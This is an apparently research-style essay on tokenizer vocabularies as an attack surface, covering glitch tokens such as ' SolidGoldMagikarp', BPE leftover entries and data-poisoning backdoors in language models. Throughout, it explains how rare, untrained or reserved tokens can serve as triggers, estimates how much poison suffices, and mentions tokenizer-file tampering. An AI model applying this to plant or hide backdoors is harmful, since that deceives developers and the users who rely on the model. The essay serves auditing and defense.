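# Tokenizer Vocabularies as an Attack Surface and Audit Target in Language Models

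## How a vocabulary is built, and what a backdoor trigger is

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, and may be a word, a piece of a word, a single byte or a control symbol. Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from a different sample of text than the training data, so a string can be in the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in training. Such an entry can make the model misbehave, and an attacker might use it as a hidden trigger.

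The gap became widely known in February 2023, when Jessica Cooper (then Rumbelow) and Matthew Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that several of OpenAI's GPT models could not repeat certain strings. They found the fault by accident while sorting the tokens of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, into clusters of similar meaning. A few odd strings repeatedly appeared nearest the cluster centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space. When told to repeat it, ChatGPT returned "distribute", and it returned "182" for " TheNitromeFan". An older GPT-3 model responded to such strings with evasions, unrelated words and occasional insults, and its output varied from run to run even at temperature zero, which should make output repeatable.

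Cooper and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens with prompts such as "please repeat this" and found 374 problem cases. They classed 133 as "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly harmless word pieces such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". ChatGPT handled the weird strings normally from the middle of that month, but the fault persisted elsewhere. In June, Willison (2023) noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read " davidjl", a single token, as "jndl" or "JDL".

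SolidGoldMagikarp is the username of a Reddit user who belonged to r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. The follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of the strange tokens to that forum's leaderboard. The " davidjl" token probably comes from davidjl123, who had 163,477 posts there. Others come from Minecraft logs, files for the game Kerbal Space Program and the back end of an online shop. Cooper and Watkins offered the "possible, partial explanation" that these strings were common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, but rare or absent in the more carefully chosen text it used to train the models.

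Later measurements mostly support them. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested many open models for under-trained tokens, meaning entries that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the vocabulary and trained the model on the same text collection, had 10 confirmed cases among 993 candidates. OLMo, which uses the same vocabulary but was trained on other text, had 178. Whether an entry is under-trained therefore depends on the training run. The well-known token " SolidGoldMagikarp", for example, is a confirmed case in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although the two models share a vocabulary. The GPT-2 result is slightly puzzling, because *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a forum post, reports that the token never appears in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Perhaps the recreation lacks some pages that the original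 had.

### Token IDs and embeddings

The tokenizer is the program, with its files, that turns text into tokens and back. It gives each token in its vocabulary a number, the token ID; the ID of " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 43453. The ID serves only to pick out a row in the input embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector per token. In the smallest GPT-2, this table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each, about 38.6 million in all. The row and the token's position in the text are all that the rest of the network receives about the token.

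At the other end the network produces a vector h and has to turn it into a prediction of the next token. It does so with an output embedding matrix, which again has one row per token. The score of token i is the dot product of its row with h, and its probability is

p(i) = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of j) over every token j in the vocabulary.

Training affects the two tables differently, as Land and Bartolo explain. An input row gets a learning signal only when its token occurs in the input. If the token never occurs, the row stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Output rows change at every step because every token's score enters the sum in the denominator, so training keeps pushing down the score of a token that is never the right answer. Some models, such as GPT-2, use one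 matrix for both tables ("tied" embeddings), so a token's row changes even if the token never occurs in the input.

This explains much of what Cooper and Watkins saw. When the input and output embeddings are in separate tables, an untrained token gives the network a more or less arbitrary input vector, and the network has learned never to produce that token. Automatic detection looks for these traces in the weights.

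### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Mismatched text is one source of under-trained tokens, but the standard method of building a vocabulary produces some even when the text matches perfectly. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted this method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), from a compression algorithm. BPE starts with single characters, counts every pair of adjacent tokens within words, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting. The final vocabulary size is the number of initial characters plus the number of merges.

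For example, a sample of text might consist of "on" four times, "once" five times and "ice" twice. The starting vocabulary is the five letters c, e, i, n and o. The pair o+n occurs nine times, c+e seven times, n+c five times and i+c twice.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + n | 9 | on | on / on·c·e / i·c·e |
| 2 | c + e | 7 | ce | on / on·ce / i·ce |
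| 3 | on + ce | 5 | once | on / once / i·ce |
| 4 | i + ce | 2 | ice | on / once / ice |

The vocabulary now has nine entries. The token "ce" occurred seven times in the sample after the second merge, but it no longer occurs after the fourth, because every instance has been merged into "once" or "ice". It stays in the vocabulary because BPE never deletes the result of a merge. (The single letters have also dropped out of use, but only because the sample is so small. In real text they still spell out rare words.) If a model were trained on this sample, "ce" would never appear as a token in its training data, but a user could still produce it by typing "niece", which is tokenized as n, i, e, ce.

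Real vocabularies contain many such leftovers. Sennrich and colleagues noticed "safeguar", which was no longer used once it had been merged into "safeguard", but they considered the problem minor because they found no such case in their test text. *BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "entucky", which is redundant once "Kentucky" exists. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" has ID 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" has 42090. These IDs follow the order of the merges, so the very next merge superseded the fragment. Some leftovers still occur occasionally. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* found " practition" 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings and broken lines, compared with 9,942 times for " practitioner".

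Developers also add reserved tokens by hand rather than through merges. Some are for control, such as marking the start of a message, and others are spares for later use, which developers may deliberately leave untrained. Some vocabulary entries are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them from ordinary text. Land and Bartolo check for this by turning an entry into text and tokenizing that text again. If this gives a different ID, the entry is unreachable.

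"Glitch token" is a looser term that covers any vocabulary entry that makes a model behave wrongly. Most known examples are under-trained, but some are not. For example, the forum post *Glitch Token Catalog* lists the two-character string ".[", which occurs in 20,604 of OpenWebText's 20,610 files.

### One string, several tokenizations

What a person sees as one string may reach the model as one token or as several, depending on its surroundings. These examples use GPT-2's vocabulary:

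| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space | one |
| "u/SolidGoldMagikarp" | four: "u", "/", "Solid", "GoldMagikarp" |
| "rawdownload" | one |
| " rawdownload", with a leading space | two: " raw", "download" |
| " petertodd", with a leading space | one |
| " repeatertodd", with a leading space | four: " repe", "ater", "t", "odd" |

A space before a string can change whether the tokenizer encodes it as one token or several. In early 2023, ChatGPT repeated rawdownload correctly when the word followed a space in a sentence. When the word was in quotation marks, with no space directly before it, the tokenizer produced a single under-trained token and ChatGPT returned "LL". Capitalization can also change the token. "fortunately", " fortunately" and "Fortunately" are separate vocabulary entries, each with its own embedding row, and the model has to learn in training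 that they mean the same thing.

Neighbouring letters can affect how a word is split because the tokenizer applies merges in the order it learned them. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* raises the puzzle of why the misspelling " practitionerr" splits into " practition" and "err" even though " practitioner" is an entry. The split occurs because the tokenizer learned "err" much earlier than " practitioner" (ID 8056 against 32110), so the merge that forms "err" runs first and uses up the "er" that " practitioner" needs. Because the visible text can mislead, checking whether a model received a given token requires looking at the IDs.

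### Poisoning, triggers and payloads

The problems described so far were accidental. The attacks start with data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an adversary controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen input is present. That input is called the trigger, and the behaviour it causes is called the payload.

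Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a harmless backdoor into a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. The poisoned samples taught it the payload, which was to switch from English to German after a trigger. On ordinary prompts, the finished model continued in English.

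Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. Suppose the payload is a switch to German. If a tester gets German on 190 of 200 prompts with the trigger and on 4 of 200 without it, the attack success rate is 95% and the false trigger rate is 2%. Souly and colleagues instead report clean accuracy, which is 100% minus the false trigger rate, or 98% in this example. They also report near-trigger accuracy, for prompts that contain a similar-looking but different string. In their language-switching runs, the attack success rate was close to 100% directly after poisoning, and the other two measures stayed high.

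Success rates from different experiments are not always comparable, because "success" depends on the payload. When the payload is a switch of language, successes are easy to count. For a second payload, gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured how much less predictable the text became after the trigger, which does not give a percentage. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records the success rate alongside the model's performance on its original task before and after poisoning. This is useful because a backdoor that ruins the model will soon be noticed.

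NIST points out that a backdoor attacker must place the trigger in the training data and later get it into an input. The trigger has to suit both steps. If it were the word "once", the payload would activate in ordinary use and somebody would notice. A string that almost nobody types keeps the false trigger rate near zero, and a vocabulary's rarely used entries provide such strings. But the model has learned almost nothing about these entries, and it is not clear whether that makes a backdoor easier or harder to plant.

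### Three faults that look alike

When a model behaves bizarrely after a user types a particular string, the cause could be any of at least three different faults. Discussions of glitch tokens often conflate them, but the nine-entry vocabulary above is enough to tell them apart.

The entry "ce" is under-trained by accident. It has no payload, and when it appears in "niece", the model's output may change unpredictably or not at all. The training counts and the embeddings provide evidence of this fault.

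Now suppose that an attacker slips documents into the training data in which German follows the words "ice once ice". This is a planted trigger. The payload is specific and repeatable, the tokenizer is in perfect order, and every token in the trigger is common, so a search for under-trained entries would find nothing wrong. (An attacker who controls the model's weights can plant a trigger without touching the data; NIST calls this model poisoning.)

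Or suppose training was clean, but somebody later edits the tokenizer file to swap the IDs of "on" and "ice". The model then receives the ID it learned for "ice" wherever the user writes "on". Because the weights are unchanged, no test of them alone can reveal the swap, but comparing the tokenizer file with a trusted copy reveals it immediately.

The faults can also combine, as when an attacker picks an accidentally under-trained token as a backdoor trigger. How much this should worry a developer depends partly on whether a token's rarity in training helps or hinders an attacker who wants to attach a payload to it, and whether single-token triggers behave differently from multi-token ones. It also depends on how reliably a developer can find under-trained, faulty and planted entries, whether repairing an entry removes the danger, and what can go wrong in the tokenizer file itself. A further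 question is whether a vocabulary audit, which systematically checks every entry for reachability, training, behaviour and integrity, is worth the effort before a model's release.

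## Theory: why token frequency affects which triggers can be learned

In theory, a token that rarely appears in clean text makes a better trigger than a common one, because little else in the training data affects how the model responds to it. The argument is fairly solid for single tokens. For phrases, the rarity of the whole phrase matters, and common words can easily form a rare phrase. In both cases, the theory doesn't predict how many poisoned examples are enough.

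### What one training step changes

Suppose the model has read some text, produced its vector h, and given each token k a probability p(k) of coming next. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, derive what happens to the two tables when they are separate. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, the output rows change as follows:

- the row of the correct next token gains η(1 − p)h, where p is the probability the model gave that token;
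- the row of every other token k loses η p(k)h.

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, that token's output row moves towards h by 0.8ηh. A wrong token with a probability of 0.001 moves away by 0.001ηh. In the input table, only weight decay changes the row of a token that is not in the input. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, both ordinary settings, each step multiplies that row by 0.99997, which leaves about 5% of it after 100,000 steps without that token.

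If a token never occurs in training, its output row only moves away from h. All such rows receive nearly the same updates, so they move in nearly the same direction. Land and Bartolo point out that the network can then lower all their scores at once by including a constant component in h.

Under plain gradient descent this drift slows down, because the push is proportional to p(k), which keeps falling. Most language models are trained with Adam instead, which divides each update by a running average of its recent size, so a small push can still produce a large update. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the gradients of all output rows sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average row where it started. Adam scales each token's update separately, which makes the average row drift.

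*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) reports a small experiment comparing gradient descent with Adam. Half of the model's 4,096 vocabulary entries never occurred in its training data. A typical unused entry had a probability of about one in 700,000 after training with gradient descent and about one in 800 billion after training with Adam.

A trigger, though, is something the model reads, so its input row matters most. Its output row mainly affects whether the model writes the trigger. If clean text never contains the token, only poisoned documents update its input row. A common word like "the" is harder to use as a trigger because every clean sentence containing it updates its row and can undo the poisoned change. Adam probably also helps the attacker. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that its running average of squared gradients is roughly proportional to a token's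 frequency. Adam divides each update by the square root of that average, so for the same gradient, the update is about ten times as large for a token 100 times rarer.

Press and Wolf show that when a model ties its input and output embeddings, the rows of the shared table change mostly as output rows do in an untied model. Untrained tokens in a tied model therefore come to resemble one another, so a backdoor attached to one might also fire on others.

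### A counting model

The competition between poisoned and clean examples is easiest to see in a model that predicts from the last token alone. Suppose that token is the trigger. In the training data it comes before the payload N_poison times and before something else N_natural times. If the model gives the payload a probability q, its total loss on these examples is

L(q) = −N_poison log q − N_natural log(1 − q).

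The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means N_poison / q = N_natural / (1 − q), and so

q = N_poison / (N_poison + N_natural).

With 250 poisoned examples and 100 natural uses, q is 250/350, or about 0.71. With 10 million natural uses, q is about 0.000025. To raise q to 0.95, the attacker needs 19 poisoned examples for every natural use, which is 1,900 in the first case and 190 million in the second.

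A model that always outputs its most likely continuation is somewhat easier to attack, because the payload only has to be more likely than any other single continuation. If the most frequent natural continuation follows the token 5% of the time, the attacker in the second case needs just over 500,000 examples, which is still 2,000 times as many as 250.

The formula does not include the total size of the training data. This fits the best-known result of Souly and colleagues, who made models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. The same 250 poisoned documents worked at every size, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. The counting model predicts this for a trigger that clean text almost never contains. If the trigger is a common word, it predicts that the attacker needs more poisoned documents as the data grows, because natural uses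 of the word multiply too.

Real models behave like counters early in training. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that their predictions first match the overall frequencies of words, then the frequencies of word pairs, and only later depend on context in subtler ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 in which this progression continued to sequences of at least five tokens. The last token can also matter even in a model that sees thousands of others. In a DNA model that Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares trained on poisoned data in *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a trigger ending in one of the most frequent tokens never worked.

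### Common words, rare phrases

When a model can use the whole sequence, the formula stays the same, but N_natural becomes the number of times the full phrase occurs in clean text.

Take a training set of one trillion tokens and three words that each make up one token in 100,000. Each word occurs 10 million times. If words fell independently, a given pair of them would occur side by side about 100 times, and a given sequence of all three would probably not occur at all. The same 250 poisoned examples therefore give a payload probability of 0.000025 if the model looks at one word, 0.71 if it looks at two, and almost 1 if it looks at three. (Words do not fall independently, of course. "Peanut butter" is far more common than chance would make it, but an attacker can choose words that have nothing to do with each other.)

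Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models with triggers of this kind. One trigger was "Zenith protocol:", which the tokenizer splits into "Zen", "ith", " protocol" and ":". The payload was to agree with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong. The training data also included decoy phrases with honest answers, each as frequent as the trigger. Two decoys contained "Zenith" and two others contained "protocol", so each word appeared with the payload only a third of the time. All five models trained this way had an attack success rate of 1.00 and correctly answered 88% of prompts without the trigger, so they must have learned the combination.

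Under the counting model, any trigger that contains a rare token is rare, but a trigger can also be rare without containing one. A search for rare tokens therefore cannot find every rare trigger.

### Which entries can serve as triggers

An attacker who can only add text to the training data needs a trigger that the tokenizer can produce from text, both in the poisoned documents and later in a prompt. Vocabulary entries fall into six classes, depending on whether the tokenizer can produce them from text and how much training they received from clean data.

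| Class of entry | Can text produce it? | Trained on clean data? | Use as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | Heavily | Poor alone, because natural uses outnumber the poison; useful within a rare phrase |
| Rare | Yes | A little | Good alone, with occasional false triggers |
| Untrained but reachable | Yes | No | No competing examples, if the text survives the developer's filters |
| Reserved | Only if the tokenizer accepts control strings in ordinary text | Varies | Open to anyone if it does; otherwise needs access to the training or serving code |
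| Unreachable | No | Usually not | Closed to poisoned text; needs direct control of token IDs or a changed tokenizer |
| Partial UTF-8 | Only as part of certain characters, if at all | Varies | The trigger has to be the whole character, usually several tokens |

Whether an attacker can use an entry in the third class as a trigger depends on why it is untrained. Land and Bartolo found that the tab character appears untrained in GPT-2, and they suspect a mismatch between how developers cleaned the training text and how users' text reaches the model. If the cleaning removed tabs from ordinary documents, it would have removed them from poisoned ones too. But if a username is untrained because the developers left out the forum it came from, an attacker can put it in a document that they do include. Training on that document also trains the entry, so it may no longer look untrained.

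Reserved entries can still appear in training data. Land and Bartolo found that the token that marks a masked word had clearly appeared in training in many models, though they expected it to be completely untrained. This is probably because code and tutorials about language models mention the token by name, and the tokenizer turns that name into the real control token. An attacker could get the control token into training data the same way, by writing its name on a web page.

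Unreachable entries often come from configuration errors. The OLMo tokenizer has more than 200 such entries, each a combination of spaces and line breaks. An entry can also change class. The tokenizer for Google's Gemma models used to split HTML tags that had their own entries, which made those entries unreachable until the developers fixed it.

UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, stores each character as one to four bytes. Partial UTF-8 entries are vocabulary entries that hold only part of a character, so a rare emoji may reach the model as several of them. Some byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so no text can produce their entries.

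### A trigger rule has to be learnable

A trigger can be a fixed string or any other rule that separates inputs that should set off the payload from those that should not. An attacker might want a rule too complicated for any defender to work out, but Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning cannot install such a rule.

If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it as a trigger. To see why, suppose the attacker labels m inputs according to the secret rule and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works, anyone can classify a new input by running the model and checking whether the payload appears. The training procedure plus this check is therefore an algorithm that learns the rule from m labelled examples. Its error rate is at most the larger of ε₁, the share of triggered inputs the model misses,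 and ε₀, the share of other inputs on which it produces the payload.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the models sorted new lists with 86–94% accuracy under the easy rule and 50–51%, which is chance, under the hard one. They still scored 82–87% on the hard-rule lists they had trained on, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

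The theorem assumes that the secret rule affects training only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. It also assumes that the model computes the rule without calling an outside service. The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, a method other researchers have used to build backdoors with cryptographic protection.

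Kaneko also concludes that a defender can reconstruct any rule that poisoning can install, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. I think this is little help to an auditor who starts with no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko says explicitly that access to the weights does not provide them.

The theorem rules out very few vocabulary triggers. Specifying a phrase from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes about 15.6 bits per token, and in standard learning theory the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the total bits. Fixed strings are therefore easy to learn, whatever tokens they contain, but longer conditions are harder to learn. When Kaneko required up to ten separate strings to be present at once, the attacker needed more examples as the number of strings rose.

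### The cost of clean data at the trigger

The argument about frequency relies on a result from *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023), since Kaneko's theorem does not include frequency. The paper studies a classifier whose inputs are points in space. The attacker takes a share ρ of the training data, shifts each of those inputs by a fixed amount (the trigger), and relabels them all as one class. The attack succeeds if the poisoned model does about as well, on both clean and triggered inputs, as a clean model does on clean inputs.

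Wang and colleagues prove lower limits on both kinds of error. When error means the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities, the limits are

error on clean inputs ≥ C₁ρg − C₂r

error on triggered inputs ≥ C₁(1 − ρ)g − C₂r.

Here g is the lowest density of clean data in a small region around the point to which the trigger moves an input, r is the model's ordinary error on the mixed training data, and C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. With enough data r usually approaches zero, and the outcome then depends on g. If clean data is dense in that region, a small ρ leaves the backdoor unreliable and a large ρ damages the model's normal behaviour. The counting model has the same trade-off. If poisoned uses of a word outnumber its 10 million natural uses by 19 to 1, the model produces the payload 95% of the time, both for the attacker and for anyone who uses the word innocently.

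At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues show that if clean data does not vary in some direction, a backdoor trigger that shifts inputs in that direction succeeds, however small the shift. An untrained token provides such a direction. If a list of token counts represents each document, the count for that token is zero in every clean document, so a single occurrence sets a poisoned document apart. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reaches the related conclusion that a backdoor is possible only if the model has room to memorize behaviour on inputs that are irrelevant to the clean data.

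How far this carries over to language models is uncertain. The proofs assume that clean data thins out steadily with distance from the centre of each class, and the experiments use simulated points and images. More seriously, the results on when an attack succeeds hold ρ fixed as the training set grows. If the number of poisoned documents stays at a few hundred while the training set grows to billions, ρ shrinks towards zero, and Wang and colleagues leave that case open.

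### Where counting goes wrong

The counting model requires no minimum number of poisoned examples. For a token with no natural uses, it gives the payload a probability of 1 after a single one, but Souly and colleagues had no success with 100 documents. The payload also matters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model, with a rare string as the trigger and an action by an AI agent as the payload. When poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the training data, the backdoor fired on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final stage of training. The counting model predicts nearly 100% in both cases, although the later training stages may have weakened the backdoor.

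*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones can strengthen a backdoor. The formula does not predict this, since in it clean examples weaken a backdoor if they contain the trigger and have no effect otherwise. In one comparison, the planted behaviour appeared at a rate of 70% after training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, but only 26% after training on 150,000 of each. Clean examples plausibly help by providing contrast, because a model that sees the trigger in most of its examples is less likely to learn that the trigger matters. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, more clean data lowered the rate.

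The formula also assumes that training ends with probabilities that match the data. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn arbitrary next-symbol probabilities less accurately than simple counting does. Adam also biases the probabilities of rare tokens downward. When a rare token is the correct answer, Adam's running average jumps, which shrinks the update. The average then decays until the token next appears, so the small downward updates in between have more effect. In Kar's small model, rare tokens ended up with about 7% of the probability that their frequency called for, compared with about 94% when Adam's average had a longer memory. This bias would affect a payload made of rare tokens more than one made of ordinary German words. Kar expects it to matter mainly in fine-tuning, where batches are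 small.

Finally, counting treats every string as separate, but a network applies what it learns about one string to similar ones. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) tested short medical phrases that were rare in public text collections similar to the models' training data. Backdoors using these phrases as triggers still fired often on inputs without the trigger. Backdoors with long, structured triggers did not, even though some parts of those triggers, such as "Answer Choices", were more common. In those tests, length appeared to matter more than rarity.

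## Poisoning experiments that vary token frequency

Experiments support the theory only in part. In the one study where a common token seems to have blocked a backdoor, the trigger was also unusually short. In a larger test on computer code, a word's rarity helped the attacker only modestly. Rarity also seems to affect what happens to a backdoor after it is planted. Triggers made of under-trained tokens have survived further training, but rare triggers seldom pass from one model to another.

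### Three triggers and two tokenizers

Koilakos and colleagues trained two kinds of DNA language model from scratch on sequences of the letters A, C, G and T. One was a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2, whose tokenizer turns each letter into one token. The other was the 800-million-parameter GENERator, whose tokenizer cuts DNA into blocks of six letters. The 4,096 possible blocks and 32 reserved tokens make a vocabulary of 4,128.

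They tried three triggers on each model. Two occur in nature: the TATA box, which helps mark where cells start reading a gene, and the site where a protein called CTCF attaches to DNA. The third was a "nullomer", a sequence that appears nowhere in the training data. Each poisoned sample was a stretch of real DNA with the trigger and a fixed payload written into it. The payload was about 1,000 As in a row for the natural triggers and a short pattern repeated many times for the nullomer.

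Evo 2 learned all three triggers. In the final models, each trigger produced the payload in all 50 test prompts that placed it after real DNA, and prompts without a trigger continued normally. GENERator learned the CTCF and nullomer triggers, with attack success rates above 95%. It never learned the TATA box trigger, even when 2% of the training samples were poisoned.

The five combinations that worked needed similar doses of poison. None had a detectable effect until poison made up about 0.35% of the samples the model had seen, and all five passed 80% success by about 0.8%. A real attacker might need more, because most of the poison came late in training and little clean data followed to weaken its effect. Both models learned the nullomer trigger slowest, which may be because its payload was more complicated. Rarity alone would predict the opposite, since the nullomer never occurred naturally.

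With a block tokenizer, a trigger's position also matters. If a sequence starts one letter later, GENERator's tokenizer cuts it into entirely different tokens, so Koilakos and colleagues aligned every trigger with the six-letter blocks. Tokenization can similarly affect poisoning in ordinary text. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) found that poisoned data built for one tokenizer failed to plant the backdoor in models that used a different one.

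### The ratio of poisoned to natural exposures

GENERator's tokenizer splits the TATA-box trigger into two tokens, ACGCCT and ATATAT. The second is the third most common block in the training data, where it occurs about 31 million times. Koilakos and colleagues argue that these natural uses overwhelmed the poison. They measure the imbalance with the ratio

ρ = N_adv / N_nat,

where N_adv is the number of poisoned samples that contain the trigger and payload, and N_nat is the number of times the trigger's last token occurs in the training data. For the TATA box this is about 27,000 divided by 31 million.

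| Trigger in GENERator | Number of tokens | ρ | Natural uses of the last token per poisoned sample | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TATA box | 2 | 0.00087 | about 1,150 | No |
| CTCF site | 3 | 0.00446 | about 225 | Yes |
| Nullomer | 4 | 0.00394 | about 255 | Yes |

The trigger that failed has the lowest ratio, by a factor of about five. Koilakos and colleagues describe the CTCF trigger's last token as three orders of magnitude rarer than ATATAT, but that is true only of its rank, which is around 1,000th, while ATATAT is third. By their figures, the CTCF token still occurs millions of times.

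A ratio based on the last token is informative only if the model relies on that token. To check this, the researchers replaced one trigger token at a time with another of similar frequency in the input to a clean GENERator model. They measured the change in its next-token prediction with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Replacing ATATAT changed the prediction by 0.295, and replacing ACGCCT changed it by 0.107. The effects were more balanced for the CTCF trigger, at 0.113, 0.155 and 0.217 from its first token to its last. For the nullomer, replacing any one token had a large effect (0.64 to 1.12), and the third token had the largest.

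Koilakos and colleagues conclude that GENERator predicts mainly from ATATAT, so it could not learn a special rule for the two tokens together. Their test is limited evidence for this because they ran it on a clean model. It shows which tokens that model uses to predict ordinary DNA, not which tokens a model could learn to use after thousands of poisoned samples. The first TATA-box token also moved the prediction about as much as the first CTCF token did, yet the CTCF trigger worked.

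The poisoned models provide better evidence. In clean data, the payload's first token, AAAAAA, follows ATATAT 0.16% of the time, or about 50,000 times in 31 million. Adding the 27,000 poisoned cases gives

(50,000 + 27,000) / 31,027,000 ≈ 0.0025.

The counting model predicts this if GENERator uses only the last token. The poisoned model's actual probability was 0.0021 in the median prompt, so for this trigger it did behave much like a last-token counter. For the CTCF trigger, the same calculation gives about 0.005, but the poisoned model's probability was 0.999, so it must have used the earlier tokens as well.

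### Why the TATA box may have failed

The ratio therefore doesn't answer the main question of why GENERator learned to use the whole trigger in two cases but not in the third, the TATA box. Koilakos and colleagues had removed the natural occurrences of the full two-token TATA trigger from the training data, so no clean example contradicted the poisoned ones. Khilar's small models did learn a token combination of this kind.

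A very common last token may be the reason. When one token already predicts the next fairly well, using earlier tokens does little to improve a model's prediction. But the TATA-box trigger was also the shortest of the three, with two tokens against three and four, so the model had less to recognize. In addition, ATATAT mostly occurs in long repeats, where the next token is ATATAT again, and a common token with more varied successors might have interfered less. Three triggers with one training run each are too few to separate these explanations.

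Comparing the two models does not settle the question either, because they differ in size, architecture and training data as well as in their tokenizers. The TATA-box triggers also differed, with 14 letters (14 tokens) for Evo 2 and 12 letters (two tokens) for GENERator.

The Evo 2 results show that a low ratio alone does not stop a trigger from working. The model trained on about 23.6 billion tokens, nearly all of them single letters, so each letter occurred roughly 6 billion times. If 1% of its 2.9 million training samples were poisoned, the ratio ρ would be about 0.000005, less than a hundredth of the value for the trigger that failed in GENERator. All three triggers still worked. A single letter of DNA predicts very little, so Evo 2 has to use a long stretch of earlier letters for any task.

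The theory is still consistent with this, because it counts natural uses of whatever part of the trigger the model relies on. It is less helpful for a vocabulary audit, because an auditor can easily count how often each token occurs but cannot tell from those counts how many tokens a given model combines. A cleaner experiment would train GENERator on several triggers of the same length that differ only in how common the last token is.

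### Near misses

Koilakos and colleagues also tested triggers with one or two letters changed. The table gives the share of prompts that still set off the payload.

| Model and trigger | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, CTCF | 40% | 8% |
| Evo 2, nullomer | 26% | 0% |
| GENERator, CTCF | 54% | 27% |
| GENERator, nullomer | 86% | 49% |

In GENERator, changing one letter replaces a whole token. The nullomer trigger therefore usually worked with one of its four tokens wrong. Changing two letters in the same block also replaces just one token, but it weakened the trigger much more. Perhaps GENERator has learned similar embeddings for blocks that differ by one letter.

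The amount of poison also affected how often sequences resembling the trigger activated the backdoor. In a separate experiment, Koilakos and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 50,000 samples, about a third of which contained CTCF sites. When they poisoned a tenth of the CTCF samples, the exact trigger worked 76% of the time and natural sequences resembling it had almost no effect. Poisoning all of the CTCF samples raised the success rates to 99.6% for the exact trigger and 32% for the natural lookalikes. Prompts containing neither never produced the payload at any dose. An attacker who uses more poison than necessary therefore makes the backdoor easier to discover by accident.

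### Ninety-six words in a line of code

The most systematic test of frequency comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* They fine-tuned the models CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART to summarize Java functions in English. The trigger was a line of code that would print a message but never runs. The payload was a fixed, false summary of what the function does.

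The experiment varied frequency by changing one word in the message and keeping the rest of the line the same. It used 96 six-letter words, each found in 0.1% to 1% of the training samples, and a separate model was trained for each word. Each training set had 10,000 samples, 10 of which contained the trigger.

Rarer words gave higher attack success rates, but the effect was small. The correlation between a word's frequency and the success rate was −0.40 for PLBART, −0.22 for CodeT5 and −0.11 for CodeT5+. Frequency therefore accounts for about 16%, 5% and 1% of the variation in success rate (the squared correlations). The CodeT5+ correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), but attacks on that model succeeded more than 88% of the time for every word, which left little variation to explain.

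Wang and colleagues also tried six Greek letters and emojis that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Across three models, 17 of the 18 runs beat the average success rate. This is the closest the study comes to testing an untrained token, but the models had already been pretrained on other data, which may have included these symbols.

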